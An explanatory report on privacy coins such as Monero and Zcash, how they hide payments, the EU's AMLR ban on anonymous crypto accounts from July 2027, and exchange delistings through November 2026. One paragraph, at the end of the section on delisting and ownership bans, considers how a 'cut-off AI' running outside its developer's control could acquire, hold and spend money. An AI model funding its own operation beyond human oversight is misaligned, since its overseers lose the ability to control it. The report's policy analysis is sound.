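# Privacy coin delistings and the EU's 2027 ban on anonymous crypto accounts

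## What privacy coins are and why exchanges matter to them

A privacy coin is a cryptocurrency whose protocol can hide the sender, the recipient or the amount of a payment. EU law calls these "anonymity-enhancing coins". Monero (XMR), which went live on 18 April 2014, hides all three in every transaction. Zcash (ZEC), which followed in 2016, lets users choose between public and hidden payments. All the Monero in circulation was worth $6.32 billion on 15 April 2026, more than any other privacy coin, according to *Deanonymizing Monero Transactions in Tor Network* (2026).

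Since 2018 many exchanges, the companies through which most people buy and sell cryptocurrency, have stopped trading privacy coins. From 10 July 2027 the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (AMLR) will also ban regulated crypto firms from keeping accounts that use such coins to obscure transactions. The reasons concern what outsiders can read from a cryptocurrency's ledger, which is easiest to explain with Bitcoin.

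### Bitcoin's public ledger

*Bitcoin*, a 2008 paper by the pseudonymous Nakamoto, proposed electronic cash that people could send to each other without a bank. A bank keeps its customers' accounts, so it can stop them from spending the same money twice. Bitcoin has no central bookkeeper, so its participants need to see every payment. The blockchain, the public record of these payments, shows the sending and receiving addresses and the amounts for each transaction, but no names. An address is a string of characters that stands for a cryptographic key, and whoever has the matching private key can spend the coins there.

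That makes Bitcoin pseudonymous, which is weaker than anonymous. A user can create a new address for every payment, but spending tends to link the addresses again. Suppose someone has 0.4 bitcoin at one address and 0.3 at another and wants to pay 0.6. The payment has to draw on both addresses and needs both private keys, so an onlooker can infer that one person controls them. Nakamoto acknowledged in the original Bitcoin paper that such transactions "necessarily reveal that their inputs were owned by the same owner". If addresses A and B fund one payment, and B and C fund another, all three probably belong to one user. Change can also link addresses. A Bitcoin user has to spend a received sum whole, so the leftover 0.1 goes back to the payer, often at a new address that an analyst can pick out.

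In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues measured how many Bitcoin addresses they could link to their owners. They made 344 transactions with exchanges, wallet services, gambling sites and shops, which showed them who controlled 1,070 addresses. Grouping addresses by shared inputs and by change then let them label more than 1.8 million addresses. The method makes mistakes. An early version of their change rule wrongly merged the exchange Mt. Gox, the illegal market Silk Road and several other services into a single owner of 1.6 million keys. In *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026), Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis were still looking for better ways to flag such false merges.

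Investigators also have to link a cluster of addresses to a person. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) describes how they do this by adding information from outside the ledger. Exchanges are the obvious source, because they know who their customers are. Meiklejohn and colleagues argued that even a highly motivated thief would struggle to stay anonymous while converting bitcoins into ordinary money, and that an agency with subpoena power was well placed to find out who was paying whom.

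Software can now do a good part of the tracing. In *AMLBench* (2026), an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra started from a few clues and followed the funds in 24 real cases. At the median, 95% of the transfers it reported were correct, and it found 66% of the transfers it was supposed to find. In the three largest cases, each with more than 48,000 relevant transfers, it found under 2%.

### How Monero hides a payment

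Monero grew out of a protocol that *CryptoNote v 2.0* (van Saberhagen, 2013) proposed to address Bitcoin's openness. The protocol aimed to make all possible senders of a payment look equally likely and to prevent anyone from proving that two payments went to the same person. Monero pursues these aims with ring signatures and stealth addresses, and it has since added a way to hide amounts.

**Stealth addresses** hide the recipient. A Monero user publishes one address, but no payment ever appears on the ledger under it. The sender's wallet makes up a new address for each payment, and only the recipient can recognise it. Cook (2025), in *How stealth addresses work in Monero*, sets out the arithmetic, which takes place on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a fixed point *G* by a secret number is easy, while working back from the result to the number is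 infeasible. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The recipient, Alice, has two secret numbers, *a* and *s*. Her published address contains the points *A = aG* (the public view key) and *S = sG* (the public spend key).
2. The sender, Bob, has a wallet that picks a random number *r* and computes *k = H(rA)*, where *H* is a hash function, a one-way scrambling of its input.
3. Bob's wallet pays the coins to the one-time address *P = kG + S* and publishes *R = rG* beside it.
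4. Alice's wallet multiplies *R* by *a*. Since *aR* and *rA* are both *arG*, it arrives at the same *k*, recomputes *P* and recognises the payment. The private key for *P* is *k + s*, which only Alice can work out.

An onlooker sees *P* and *R* but cannot connect either to Alice's published address. Two payments to the same shop therefore go to two addresses that appear unrelated. *No Country for Old Privacy* (2026) points out that this defeats any analysis that relies on people reusing an address. Alice can also give her private view key *a* to an accountant, who can then see incoming payments but cannot spend the money. The Monero project's page *Stealth Address* cautions that this is unreliable for auditing because the key does not track outgoing payments.

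**Ring signatures** hide the sender. When Alice spends a coin, her wallet lists it alongside fifteen decoys, which are other people's coins picked from the ledger. The signature proves that the signer has the private key to one of the sixteen coins without showing which. The owners of the decoys play no part.

Because Monero hides which coin Alice spent, it needs a way to stop her from spending that coin again. Her wallet computes a number called a key image from the coin's private key and attaches it to the signature. The same coin always produces the same key image, whatever the decoys, and the network rejects any key image that has already been used. The key image does not reveal which coin it came from.

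*Ring Confidential Transactions* (Noether and Mackenzie, 2016) gives a limit on an attacker's chance of identifying the real signer. If a ring has *n* members and the attacker already holds the keys of *t* decoys, that chance should be at most 1/(*n* − *t*), plus a negligible amount. In a ring of sixteen, this is about 6% for an attacker with no keys and 10% for one with the keys of six decoys. The limit applies only to the signature. A wallet that picks implausible decoys can reveal much more, as *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* (Möser, Soska and colleagues, 2017) showed for Monero's early years.

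**Confidential amounts** hide how much is being sent. In Monero's first years amounts were visible, and a decoy had to be worth exactly as much as the real coin, so anyone spending an unusual sum had few decoys to choose from. Noether and Mackenzie's scheme, which the network began to accept in January 2017, replaces each amount with a commitment, which the sender cannot change and nobody else can read. Commitments can be added together, so anyone can check that the coins going into a transaction equal the coins coming out plus the fee, without seeing the hidden amounts.

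That check alone would not stop someone from spending 5 coins and creating one output of 1,005 and another of minus 1,000. The totals would balance, but the cheat would have 1,000 new coins. Each transaction therefore includes a range proof, which shows that every hidden amount is zero or more without revealing it.

The three devices are not equally strong. Monero's technical specifications describe the privacy of recipients and amounts as "strong" but that of senders as only "probabilistic". The developers plan to replace rings with a system called FCMP++, which would greatly enlarge the set of possible senders. EconoTimes' *Monero's FCMP++ Privacy Plan Would Replace Ring Signatures* (2026) reported that the system was not active and had no launch date as of 20 October 2026.

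### Zcash and optional shielding

Zcash has two kinds of address. Payments between transparent addresses work as in Bitcoin, where the sender, recipient and amount are public. Payments between shielded addresses encrypt all three, but according to Zcash's documentation, anyone can still see that a transaction took place and its fee. Users can also move coins between the two kinds of address, and the transparent side of these transfers is public.

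The owner of a shielded address can share a viewing key, which lets others inspect the address but not spend from it. According to Electric Coin Company's *Explaining viewing keys*, the key shows the amount, memo and target address of every transaction the address has sent or received. Unlike a Monero view key, it covers outgoing payments as well as incoming ones. An owner who wants to disclose less can prove a single payment.

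An exchange can trade Zcash without ever handling shielded coins. Electric Coin Company, which develops Zcash, told regulators in its *Zcash Regulatory Brief* (2019) that a firm can accept and pay out only transparent coins, and it presented the currency as compatible with international anti-money-laundering standards. The company had an interest in making this case, but the technical claim is correct. Exchanges don't have this option with Monero, which has no transparent version.

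### What exchanges do, and what they must know

Neither currency needs an exchange to function. A user can keep coins in a self-hosted wallet, whose keys only the user holds, and send them directly to anyone else with a wallet. Exchanges are useful because they bring many buyers and sellers together, which produces a price everyone can see and enough liquidity for someone to sell a large amount without pushing the price down much. They also have bank accounts, so customers can turn coins into euros or dollars and pay a landlord who doesn't accept cryptocurrency.

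*Monero's Decentralized P2P Exchanges* (Kopyciok, Victor and Schmid, 2025) cites a figure of nearly three trillion dollars for trading on centralised exchanges in December 2024, across all cryptocurrencies. Some tools for trading without an exchange still rely on one for prices. UnstoppableSwap is a program for atomic swaps, which let two people trade bitcoin for Monero without an intermediary holding the funds, but its sellers' software takes its price from the exchange Kraken by default.

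Most jurisdictions require exchanges to verify their customers' identities, a process called KYC ("know your customer"), and to monitor transactions for signs of money laundering. The Travel Rule, a standard from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), also requires providers to collect and pass on details of the sender and recipient of a crypto transfer. The FATF, an intergovernmental body that sets policy against money laundering, recommends that countries apply the full requirement above a threshold of 1,000 dollars or euros. The rule is hard to apply to transfers to self-hosted wallets, because there is no company at the other end to receive the details.

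Monero makes it hard for an exchange to monitor where customers' coins come from and where they go. The exchange can still check a customer's passport, and it knows how much Monero each customer deposits and withdraws. If a customer deposits bitcoin, the exchange can also trace the coins back through the ledger and look for a hacked company or a ransomware gang among the earlier addresses. A Monero deposit leads back only to a ring of sixteen possible sources, each with a ring of its own, and there are no addresses to compare with a list of suspects. Withdrawals are just as hard to trace once they leave the exchange. The exchange can ask a customer where the money came from, but it cannot check the answer against the ledger.

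Kopyciok and colleagues, one of whom works for the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs, conclude that such technology can make transaction monitoring largely ineffective. They think regulation probably explains most of the delistings, but note that exchanges often give no reason.

### Delisting, bans on firms and bans on ownership

News reports often conflate three measures that differ in whom they restrict. A delisting is a company's own decision to stop trading a coin, and the company usually ends deposits and withdrawals afterwards. The decision applies only to that company and may cover only some regions. Kraken, for example, phased out Monero in the European Economic Area at the end of 2024. A ban on regulated firms, such as the AMLR's, requires every exchange and custodian under the law to avoid the coin, even those willing to manage the risk, but it does not target people who keep coins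 in their own wallets. A ban on ownership would make it unlawful for a private person to have the coin at all. It would also be much harder to enforce, because the authorities would have to find coins whose ledger does not show who has them.

These differences matter for the recent question of how a cut-off AI could pay for things. A cut-off AI is a system that runs outside its developer's control and cannot use an identified account at a bank, an exchange or a cloud provider. To pay for anything, such as the computers it runs on, it would have to acquire money, hold it, exchange it for whatever a seller accepts, and spend it. Holding coins requires little more than keeping a private key secret, but each of the other steps needs a willing counterparty. Delistings and the AMLR can change the supply of willing counterparties much more than they can change the cryptography.

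## The legal texts: what the EU rule forbids and what it leaves lawful

The EU's ban is a single sentence in Article 79(1) of the AMLR, officially *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024). Because the AMLR is a regulation, it will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027, without the need for national laws. Article 79 forbids certain firms from keeping certain accounts, so whether the ban applies depends largely on what an account allows and who keeps it. People often shorten this to "the EU bans privacy coins", which is a poor summary of the law but may turn out to be a fair forecast of what exchanges will do.

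### Article 79(1), clause by clause

The sentence binds credit institutions (mostly banks), financial institutions and crypto-asset service providers. Naming the crypto firms is redundant, because the AMLR's definition of a financial institution already includes them. The AMLR takes its definition of a crypto-asset service provider from MiCA, the EU's 2023 Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation. That definition covers businesses that provide clients with services such as exchange, custody or a trading platform. The AMLR's version does not cover firms that only give advice, or private persons.

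The list of forbidden accounts starts with those that have no identified holder, whether at a bank or a crypto firm. Much of this is old law, since the EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive already banned anonymous accounts. A table at the end of the AMLR lists Article 79(1) as the successor to that ban.

A catch-all then bars firms from keeping any other account that hides who the customer is, or that allows "the anonymisation or increased obfuscation of transactions, including through anonymity-enhancing coins". If an exchange has a customer's passport and tax number on file, her Monero account is not anonymous in the ordinary sense. But the account still seems to be banned, however thorough the identity checks, because she can use it to send and receive coins that the exchange cannot trace.

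The words "increased" and "including" are open to interpretation. "Increased" implies a comparison, presumably with an ordinary transfer on a public ledger, but the AMLR gives no baseline. "Including" makes privacy coins one example of a wider class, so the ban could also cover an account that obscured the trail of ordinary bitcoin transactions.

The second paragraph of Article 79(1) requires firms to identify the owners and beneficiaries of existing anonymous accounts before anyone uses them again. Identification can't fix an account that holds privacy coins. If a verified customer still has 20 XMR at a custodian on 10 July 2027, the account would break the rule even though the firm knows who owns it. The AMLR sets no winding-down period for such balances. By contrast, it gives companies until 10 July 2029 to convert bearer shares, which belong to whoever has the certificate, and a further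 year before the shares are cancelled. Firms with Monero customers therefore need to return or convert the coins before the ban starts.

Under Article 21, a firm that cannot complete its customer checks must end the relationship, but it does not have to dispose of the customer's assets if it has a duty to protect them. It is unclear whether a custodian could rely on the same reasoning to hold a customer's frozen Monero after July 2027.

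### The definition and the recital

Article 2 defines anonymity-enhancing coins as crypto-assets with "built-in features designed to make crypto-asset transfer information anonymous", whether "systematically or optionally". Monero hides transfers systematically and Zcash optionally, so both qualify. Bitcoin does not, because its users need outside tools to obscure a payment. Read literally, the definition also seems to cover Litecoin, a large coin that few people have in mind when they talk about a ban on privacy coins. Litecoin is otherwise transparent, but it added optional confidential transfers in 2022.

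Recital 160 gives the lawmakers' reasons for the ban. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. According to this one, anonymous accounts and similar instruments prevent firms from tracing transfers, spotting linked transactions and checking customers properly. It describes the ban as covering the "provision and the custody" of such accounts by crypto firms. It excludes makers of hardware and software and providers of self-hosted wallets from the ban if they have no access to or control over the wallets.

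### The rules that already apply

MiCA already restricts privacy coins, ahead of the 2027 ban. It has applied in full since 30 December 2024, according to Transparency International EU's *European Union's legislative framework on virtual assets crypto* (2026), though firms that were already operating had a transition period that ended by 1 July 2026. Article 76(3), numbered Article 68 in drafts and older commentary, requires a trading platform's rules to exclude any coin with an "inbuilt anonymisation function" unless the platform's operator can identify the coin's holders and their transaction history. The text is in *Article 76 Operation of a trading platform for crypto-assets*, a page on the website of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator.

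The exception is almost useless for Monero, because a platform can identify its own customers but cannot trace their coins' history on the ledger. An EU trading platform that follows MiCA therefore cannot admit Monero today, whatever happens in 2027. Article 76(3) covers only admission to trading, so it does not stop a custodian that runs no trading platform from storing Monero for clients, a gap that the AMLR will close.

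Transfers between exchanges and self-hosted wallets come under Regulation (EU) 2023/1113, the EU's version of the Travel Rule. LexisNexis' *EU Recast WTR2 Cryptoasset Transfers* gives 30 December 2024 as the regulation's starting date. A firm must collect details of the sender and recipient even when no other firm is involved in the transfer. When a customer sends more than 1,000 euros to a self-hosted address, the firm must also assess whether the customer controls that address.

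Article 40 of the AMLR also requires firms to assess the risk of transfers to and from self-hosted wallets and to take at least one measure in response. A firm can verify the identity of the person behind the address, ask where the coins came from or are going, monitor the transfers more closely, or choose another suitable measure. Withdrawals to a self-hosted wallet remain lawful, but exchanges have reasons to ask questions about them and possibly to refuse some.

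### Four cases

Article 79 forbids exchange accounts that let customers deposit, store and withdraw Monero, which is plainly the case the drafters had in mind. The article does not mention listing, so its effect there is less clear. If customers could buy and sell Monero on the exchange's books but never move any in or out, they would make no transactions on Monero's ledger, and their accounts would arguably obscure nothing. MiCA's rule would still be an obstacle to listing Monero on a trading platform.

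Another possible gap is that a broker might sell Monero in a single transaction and send it straight to the buyer's own wallet, without opening an account. On a literal reading, the broker might not be "keeping" an account. It would still have to verify the buyer's identity even for a small purchase, and carry out the full set of checks for purchases of 1,000 euros or more. A supervisor would probably object that this defeats the purpose of the rule, and a cautious firm would not base its business on that reading.

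A developer who publishes a Monero wallet that stores keys only on the user's device is in a much safer position, because the developer provides software and controls nobody's funds. If the same developer kept copies of the keys to move customers' coins for them, the exclusion in the recital would no longer help. Backup services fall between these two cases. A company might store one fragment of a key that is useless without a second fragment, and the recital's phrase "access to or control over" does not settle how much of a key amounts to control.

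An individual who keeps Monero in her own wallet does not break the AMLR by owning, receiving or spending it, but she loses the ability to buy more or exchange it for euros on an EU exchange. Money laundering remains a crime whichever coin she uses. Patrick Hansen, a crypto policy specialist, has repeatedly corrected claims that the AMLR will outlaw self-custody or anonymous bitcoin payments. In a post that MEXC republished, he pointed out that the duties fall on crypto-asset service providers, not on people who hold their own coins.

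Two individuals who trade directly are also outside Article 79, since neither keeps an account for the other. If one pays in cash, the AMLR's new 10,000-euro limit on cash payments does not apply either, because it exempts payments between people who are not acting professionally. But a person who buys and sells Monero for a stream of customers may be providing an exchange service under MiCA, and would then need authorisation and be subject to the same ban as a large exchange. The law sets no number of trades at which a hobby becomes a business.

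### Zcash in public form, and mixing services

The harder case is an exchange that accepts and pays out only transparent Zcash, an arrangement Electric Coin Company presented to regulators in 2019. Zcash would still count as an anonymity-enhancing coin, even though every deposit and withdrawal would be public.

Legal commentaries describe the ban in ways that would give different answers on whether firms may keep offering Zcash. *New limit to large cash payments and prohibition of anonymous instruments*, by the law firm CMS, follows the statute and lists the kinds of account that firms may not keep. On that reading, the answer depends on what a particular account lets its holder do, and an account that allows only transparent Zcash transactions might be lawful. Mondaq's *EU vs crypto anonymity* describes a ban on "anonymous crypto accounts and privacy coins". If that is right, firms must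 drop Zcash because it is labelled a privacy coin.

The narrower reading fits the words better. Article 79 treats coins as a means "through" which an account obscures transactions, and here the account obscures none. A customer could withdraw transparent Zcash and shield it in her own wallet, just as she could withdraw bitcoin and swap it for Monero. If what she did after withdrawal counted, no crypto account would be lawful.

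Supporters of the wider reading can argue that lawmakers must have included the word "optionally" for a reason. But the word would still have an effect on the narrower reading, since it would cover exchanges that let customers use shielded addresses. Deposits are a better objection to the narrower reading, because transparent coins may have been shielded an hour earlier, which breaks the trail of past transactions. However, the exchange can see on the ledger that the coins had been shielded and could refuse them.

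Article 76(3) of MiCA is similarly ambiguous. If "holders" means everyone who has the coin, no platform could identify them for Bitcoin either. If it means the platform's own customers, a transparent-only Zcash listing has a reasonable claim to the exception. Exchanges may not want to test which reading is right, since their compliance departments have little to gain from doing so. According to CPO Magazine, regulated firms will very likely drop Zcash and Monero entirely.

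Mixing services pool many users' coins and pay them out so that outsiders cannot match deposits to withdrawals. A company that takes custody of customers' bitcoin to do this would probably be a crypto-asset service provider, and its accounts would allow "increased obfuscation" even without any privacy coin. Software that lets users mix coins among themselves while keeping their own keys looks more like the software the recital excludes.

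The AMLR does not forbid an exchange from accepting bitcoin from a mixer. However, it lists products and transactions that might favour anonymity among its signs of higher risk, so such a deposit can oblige the exchange to investigate further.

### From the 2022 leak to the adopted text

The European Commission proposed the anti-money-laundering package in July 2021, and the rules on crypto transfers moved fastest. Governments agreed on their negotiating mandate on 1 December 2021, and Parliament confirmed its own on 6 April 2022 (Council of the European Union, 2022). Opponents in Parliament were already warning of legal challenges over privacy, according to IAPP's *European Parliament passes proposal to end anonymous crypto transactions* (2022).

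The drafts became less strict on mixers as those talks went on. Earlier versions listed transfers involving mixers as high-risk factors for money laundering. Blockworks' *Leaked EU Docs Warn Members to Clamp Down on Crypto Mixers* reported that the draft of 30 September 2022 only instructed the European Banking Authority to pay them particular attention.

Privacy coins became news on 15 November 2022, when the press reported on leaked amendments to the separate bill that became the AMLR. Czech officials, who were chairing the talks among governments, had drafted them. CoinDesk's *Privacy-Enhancing Crypto Coins Could Be Banned Under Leaked EU Plans* (2022) reported that banks and crypto providers might no longer be able to deal in Zcash, Monero and Dash. The Block's *European AML rules could ban privacy coins* (2022) repeated the story the same day. Both reports made clear that the plan was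 aimed at firms, but the headline phrase "ban privacy coins" has lasted.

Parliament's version of the bill went further by restricting self-hosted wallets. Its Article 59a would have stopped people from using them to accept or transfer 1,000 euros or more. The European Fintech Association, an industry group, asked lawmakers in its *Position paper on crypto assets under the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* to delete the limit or at least raise it to match the one on cash. It also objected to Article 31a, which would have required exchanges to verify the owners of self-hosted wallets who were not their customers.

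The industry won most of this argument. The adopted AMLR limits large payments only when they are made in cash, and it lets exchanges choose among several measures, one of which is verifying the wallet's owner. The lack of a limit on crypto payments matters more for private use of Monero than the wording of Article 79 does, because a limit would have extended the law to payments that involve no exchange. As adopted, the restrictions fall almost entirely on firms.

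Parliament approved the final text on 24 April 2024 and the Council on 30 May. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 31 May. It entered into force on 9 July 2024 and applies from 10 July 2027.

### The wrong date, and what AMLA has settled

The ban applies from 10 July 2027 under Article 90 of the AMLR, as Nonnemann's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* states. Several reports, including CPO Magazine's and the headline of Aki's *Crypto Accounts Purged*, give 1 July instead. The error may come from a separate process with its own timetable. Aki's article connects 1 July 2027 with the criteria for placing large crypto firms, active in at least six member states, under direct EU supervision.

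AMLA, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt, writes detailed rules under the AMLR and is due to start directly supervising selected high-risk financial firms in 2028. National authorities will supervise the rest, so they will probably be the first to decide what counts as an obscuring account.

AMLA's rule-making is running late. The AMLR set a deadline of 10 July 2026 for draft standards on customer checks. The final report, AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), is dated 30 September and followed a consultation that drew 325 responses. The next day AMLA announced that it had sent the European Commission this draft and two others, one on distinguishing lasting customer relationships from occasional transactions and one on controls within company groups. It proposed that all three apply six months after they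 enter into force. To apply by 10 July 2027, when the ban begins, they would have to enter into force by 10 January, little more than three months after AMLA submitted them. If they enter into force later, the ban will begin before the detailed rules on customer checks apply.

AMLA consulted in April 2026 on how firms should assess their own risks, as Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA consults on group-wide requirements and business-wide risk assessment* (2026) reported. Paperjam's *Risque anti-blanchiment* covers the resulting guidelines. Guidelines on self-hosted wallets are due by 10 July 2027, when exchanges must start to comply with Article 40.

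None of the three draft standards covers the scope of the ban. Article 79(1) does not require AMLA to define "increased obfuscation", and the ban applies whether or not anyone does. Exchanges that want an official answer on transparent Zcash may have to get it from a supervisor or, eventually, the EU's Court of Justice.

Article 79 also sets no fine. A companion law, Directive (EU) 2024/1640, covers sanctions against firms, and each member state has to write it into its own legislation. The penalty for keeping a forbidden account will therefore depend partly on where the exchange is based.

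### The case for the ban and the case against it

The argument for the ban is that a firm cannot meet its legal duties without a readable ledger. Those duties include noticing when someone splits a large sum into many small payments and, where necessary, checking the source of funds. According to CPO Magazine, the main reason for the new rules is the use of privacy coins in ransom payments and terrorist financing.

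The AMLR usually handles risk by requiring more checks, and it does so for self-hosted wallets, which are also hard to see into. For privacy coins, it bans accounts instead. The best argument for this difference is that extra checks need data to check against, and Monero's ledger offers very little. The argument is much weaker for Zcash, whose owners can share a viewing key. Lawmakers could have allowed accounts on condition that customers disclose this key, but they put both coins in one category.

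Critics of the ban point out that ordinary cryptocurrency transactions are public. A tenant who pays rent in bitcoin may reveal her savings and some of her past spending to anyone who looks, whereas a bank transfer would not show the landlord her balance. CPO Magazine acknowledged this kind of legitimate use in its coverage of the 2022 leak. The EU states in the AMLR that the regulation respects the rights to private life and data protection, and the freedom to conduct a business. A court challenge would probably depend on whether a complete ban on anonymous crypto accounts goes further than necessary.

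The rules on cash strengthen the critics' case. Cash leaves no ledger, yet the AMLR permits it up to 10,000 euros in business and sets no limit between private individuals. Defenders of the ban can answer that large sums of cash are slow and risky to move across a border, while Monero can be sent in minutes. That is a good reason to treat large Monero transfers more strictly than cash, but a weaker reason to stop a verified customer from keeping 50 euros' worth at an exchange.

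Another objection to the ban is that it could make some Monero users harder to trace, which should worry the police as much as privacy advocates. Investigators can ask an exchange for its records of customers' Monero deposits and withdrawals. Customers who give up Monero after the ban will no longer need to be monitored for it, but those who move to private trades or to firms outside the EU will leave fewer records, or none that a European investigator can easily obtain.

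## The record of delistings from 2018 to December 2026

Exchanges began removing privacy coins in 2018, nine years before the EU's ban applies. Exchanges in Japan and South Korea did so first, under pressure from regulators there. Large international exchanges followed one at a time, usually with little explanation. The table includes only the reasons that the exchanges gave.

| Exchange and region | Coins | Stated reason | Trading ended | Withdrawals ended |
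|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincheck, Japan | Monero, Zcash, Dash, one other | Money-laundering controls | 18 June 2018 | – |
| Upbit, South Korea | Monero, Zcash, Dash, three others | Money-laundering risk | 30 September 2019 | – |
| OKEx Korea | Monero and others | Travel Rule | October 2019 | – |
| Bittrex, United States | Monero, Zcash, Dash | No law named | 15 January 2021 | – |
| Huobi, worldwide | Seven, including Monero, Zcash and Dash | Financial regulations, no law named | September 2022 | – |
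| Binance, four EU states | Twelve, including Monero, Zcash and Dash | EU duty to monitor transactions | Plan of May 2023, reversed | – |
| OKX, worldwide | Monero, Zcash, Dash and others | User feedback, own guideline | January 2024 | – |
| Binance, worldwide | Monero | Periodic review of listings | 20 February 2024 | 20 May 2024 |
| Kraken, European Economic Area | Monero | Regulatory changes | 31 October 2024 | 31 December 2024 |
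| MEXC, worldwide | Monero, Dash | – | 17 November 2026 | – |
| KuCoin, worldwide | Monero | Platform policies | 30 November 2026 | Due 31 December 2026 |

### Japan and South Korea

In January 2018 thieves stole about half a billion dollars' worth of the cryptocurrency NEM from Coincheck, a Tokyo exchange. NEM was not a privacy coin, but the theft led to closer supervision of the whole industry. Coincheck dropped Monero, Zcash and Dash that June, saying it needed stronger controls against money laundering. Japan's association of crypto exchanges then adopted rules that kept hard-to-trace coins off its members' platforms.

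South Korean exchanges delisted privacy coins in the autumn of 2019, a few months after the FATF extended its Travel Rule to crypto firms. OKEx Korea said it could not comply with the rule for these coins, one of the few cases in which an exchange named the specific requirement it could not meet. From March 2021, South Korean law also barred registered exchanges from handling privacy coins.

Japan's and South Korea's restrictions on privacy coins apply to exchanges, not to private owners. Blockworks' *Binance backtracks on delisting privacy coins in some EU nations* overstates them by saying that both countries banned the coins outright.

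### Bittrex, Huobi, OKX and Binance

The next removals are harder to explain because the exchanges operated in many countries and told customers very little. Bittrex dropped the three best-known privacy coins in January 2021 without naming a law. Huobi removed seven in September 2022 and cited only financial regulations in general.

OKX announced its privacy coin removals in December 2023 as part of a delisting of nearly two dozen tokens, according to Blockworks' *Empire Newsletter*. CryptoRank reported that OKX cited user feedback and its own delisting guideline, and did not link the decision to the coins' privacy features. Regulation is a reasonable but unconfirmed explanation.

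In May 2023 Binance, the world's largest exchange, planned to restrict twelve privacy coins for customers in France, Italy, Poland and Spain. Within weeks it dropped the plan and told Blockworks that it had revised how it classified privacy coins to comply with EU requirements. It added that EU rules required exchanges to be able to monitor transactions in the coins they listed. This is an odd reason to keep Monero, because its ledger had not become any easier to monitor.

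The reprieve lasted about eight months. In early January 2024 Binance put a "monitoring tag", a warning that a coin is under closer review, on Monero and a number of others. In February it announced that it would remove Monero, this time for customers everywhere. The Block's *Binance to delist Monero after previously adding 'monitoring tag;' XMR drops 15%* reported that Monero's markets against bitcoin, ether and the dollar-linked coin tether would close.

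Forkast's *Monero sinks as Binance announces delisting* reported that Binance also removed Aragon, Multichain and Vai on the same day. None of these three is a privacy coin. Binance attributed all four removals to its regular review of listings, which considers factors such as trading volume and project quality. It may well have had regulators in mind when it removed Monero, but it did not tell customers so.

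### Kraken's withdrawal from Europe

Kraken's delisting of Monero is the strongest evidence of EU law's influence. Kraken stopped Monero trading and deposits in Ireland and Belgium in May 2024 and ended support there in June. In the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), it ended trading on 31 October and withdrawals on 31 December. MiCA's restriction on listing privacy coins took full effect on 30 December.

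Kraken cited regulatory changes and continued to offer Monero in other parts of the world, as an exchange would if it wanted to keep the business but had to obey a regional law. That law was probably MiCA rather than the AMLR, whose ban was still two and a half years away.

### KuCoin and MEXC in November 2026

KuCoin announced on 26 November 2026 that it would stop trading Monero four days later. It had already closed deposits and said it would not reopen them, so people who held Monero in their own wallets could not send it to KuCoin to sell during the last four days of trading.

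EconoTimes' *Four Monero Spot Pairs Face KuCoin Delisting on Nov. 30* (2026) gives the timetable for KuCoin's withdrawal of Monero services. On 27 November KuCoin closed a savings product that paid interest on Monero and moved customers' coins and earnings to their main accounts. On 30 November it shut its conversion service for Monero at 03:00 UTC and automated trading at 06:00. At 08:00 it closed the four remaining markets, which paired Monero with bitcoin, ether and the dollar-linked coins USDT and USDC.

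KuCoin stopped accepting Monero as collateral for loans the same day. Customers who had borrowed against their coins had four days to repay or pledge something else, or they risked a forced sale of their collateral.

Customers can still withdraw Monero until 08:00 UTC on 31 December, though KuCoin has reserved the right to close withdrawals sooner if the Monero network has technical problems. KuCoin may convert any coins left after the deadline into stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value in dollars), but it does not guarantee this, so customers who miss the deadline could be left with a balance they can't sell or move.

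This was a quick exit. Binance gave two weeks' notice before it ended trading in 2024 and then allowed three months for withdrawals.

KuCoin was also a more important market for Monero than most of the exchanges that had delisted it earlier. *Monero's Delisting Nightmare Continues* (Belov, 2026) cites a CoinGecko snapshot from 26 November that ranked KuCoin as the most active venue for the coin, with about $62.6 million of trading against USDT in 24 hours. The announcement probably raised that day's figure. KuCoin cited its platform policies as the reason for the delisting and did not identify any regulatory requirement.

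MEXC, a rival exchange, had ended spot trading in Monero nine days before KuCoin's announcement. Spot trading means buying and selling the coin itself rather than contracts on its price. MEXC also dropped Dash. On 6 November the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) had ordered American financial institutions to stop sending money to MEXC or receiving money from it. *FinCEN Ordered U.S. Financial Institutions to Cut Off MEXC Global* (2026) reported the Treasury's finding that MEXC had facilitated at least $16 billion in transactions connected with cybercrime and with sanctions evasion by Iran, North Korea and Russia.

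The order takes effect 30 days after its publication on 10 November. *MEXC Is Being Cut Off From US Banks* (Stone, 2026) reports that the order does not freeze customers' accounts, but that other exchanges were already holding or refusing transfers from MEXC by 12 November. Dubai's crypto regulator, VARA, had fined MEXC in June for operating without a licence and for signing up users without the required identity checks (VARA, *Enforcement Notices*, 2026).

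Nobody has shown that the order led MEXC to delist Monero, and the Treasury's reported findings concern the exchange's dealings with sanctioned parties. But Monero trading ended only eleven days after the order, and an exchange in that position has an obvious motive to drop a coin that makes it look careless about money laundering.

### Where Monero still trades

Kraken is the clearest example of a large exchange that still lists Monero. The price chart in Belov's article comes from Kraken's Monero/US dollar market, which was active on 26 November. Customers in the European Economic Area cannot use that market, and Kraken dropped Monero for British customers in 2021.

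Gate.io's position is less certain. arnoldnakamura's *Monero Delisted from Exchanges* (2026), a page run by a Monero dealer, listed it in March 2026 as offering the coin in some regions. That listing may be out of date, since the market lost two large exchanges in November. The page also has some dates wrong. It puts OKX's removal of Monero in November 2024, ten months after it happened.

### Dubai and the United States

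Dubai's rules on privacy coins are close to the EU's and took effect sooner. In January 2026 the regulator of its international financial centre, a free zone with its own financial laws, banned licensed firms from dealing in privacy coins. VARA, which covers the rest of the emirate, had adopted a similar ban in 2023. MEXC's *Monero Usage Holds Firm Despite Exchange Delistings, TRM Labs Finds* (2026) lists Dubai among the regulatory hubs that have banned Monero, but the ban, like the EU's, applies to what licensed businesses may offer.

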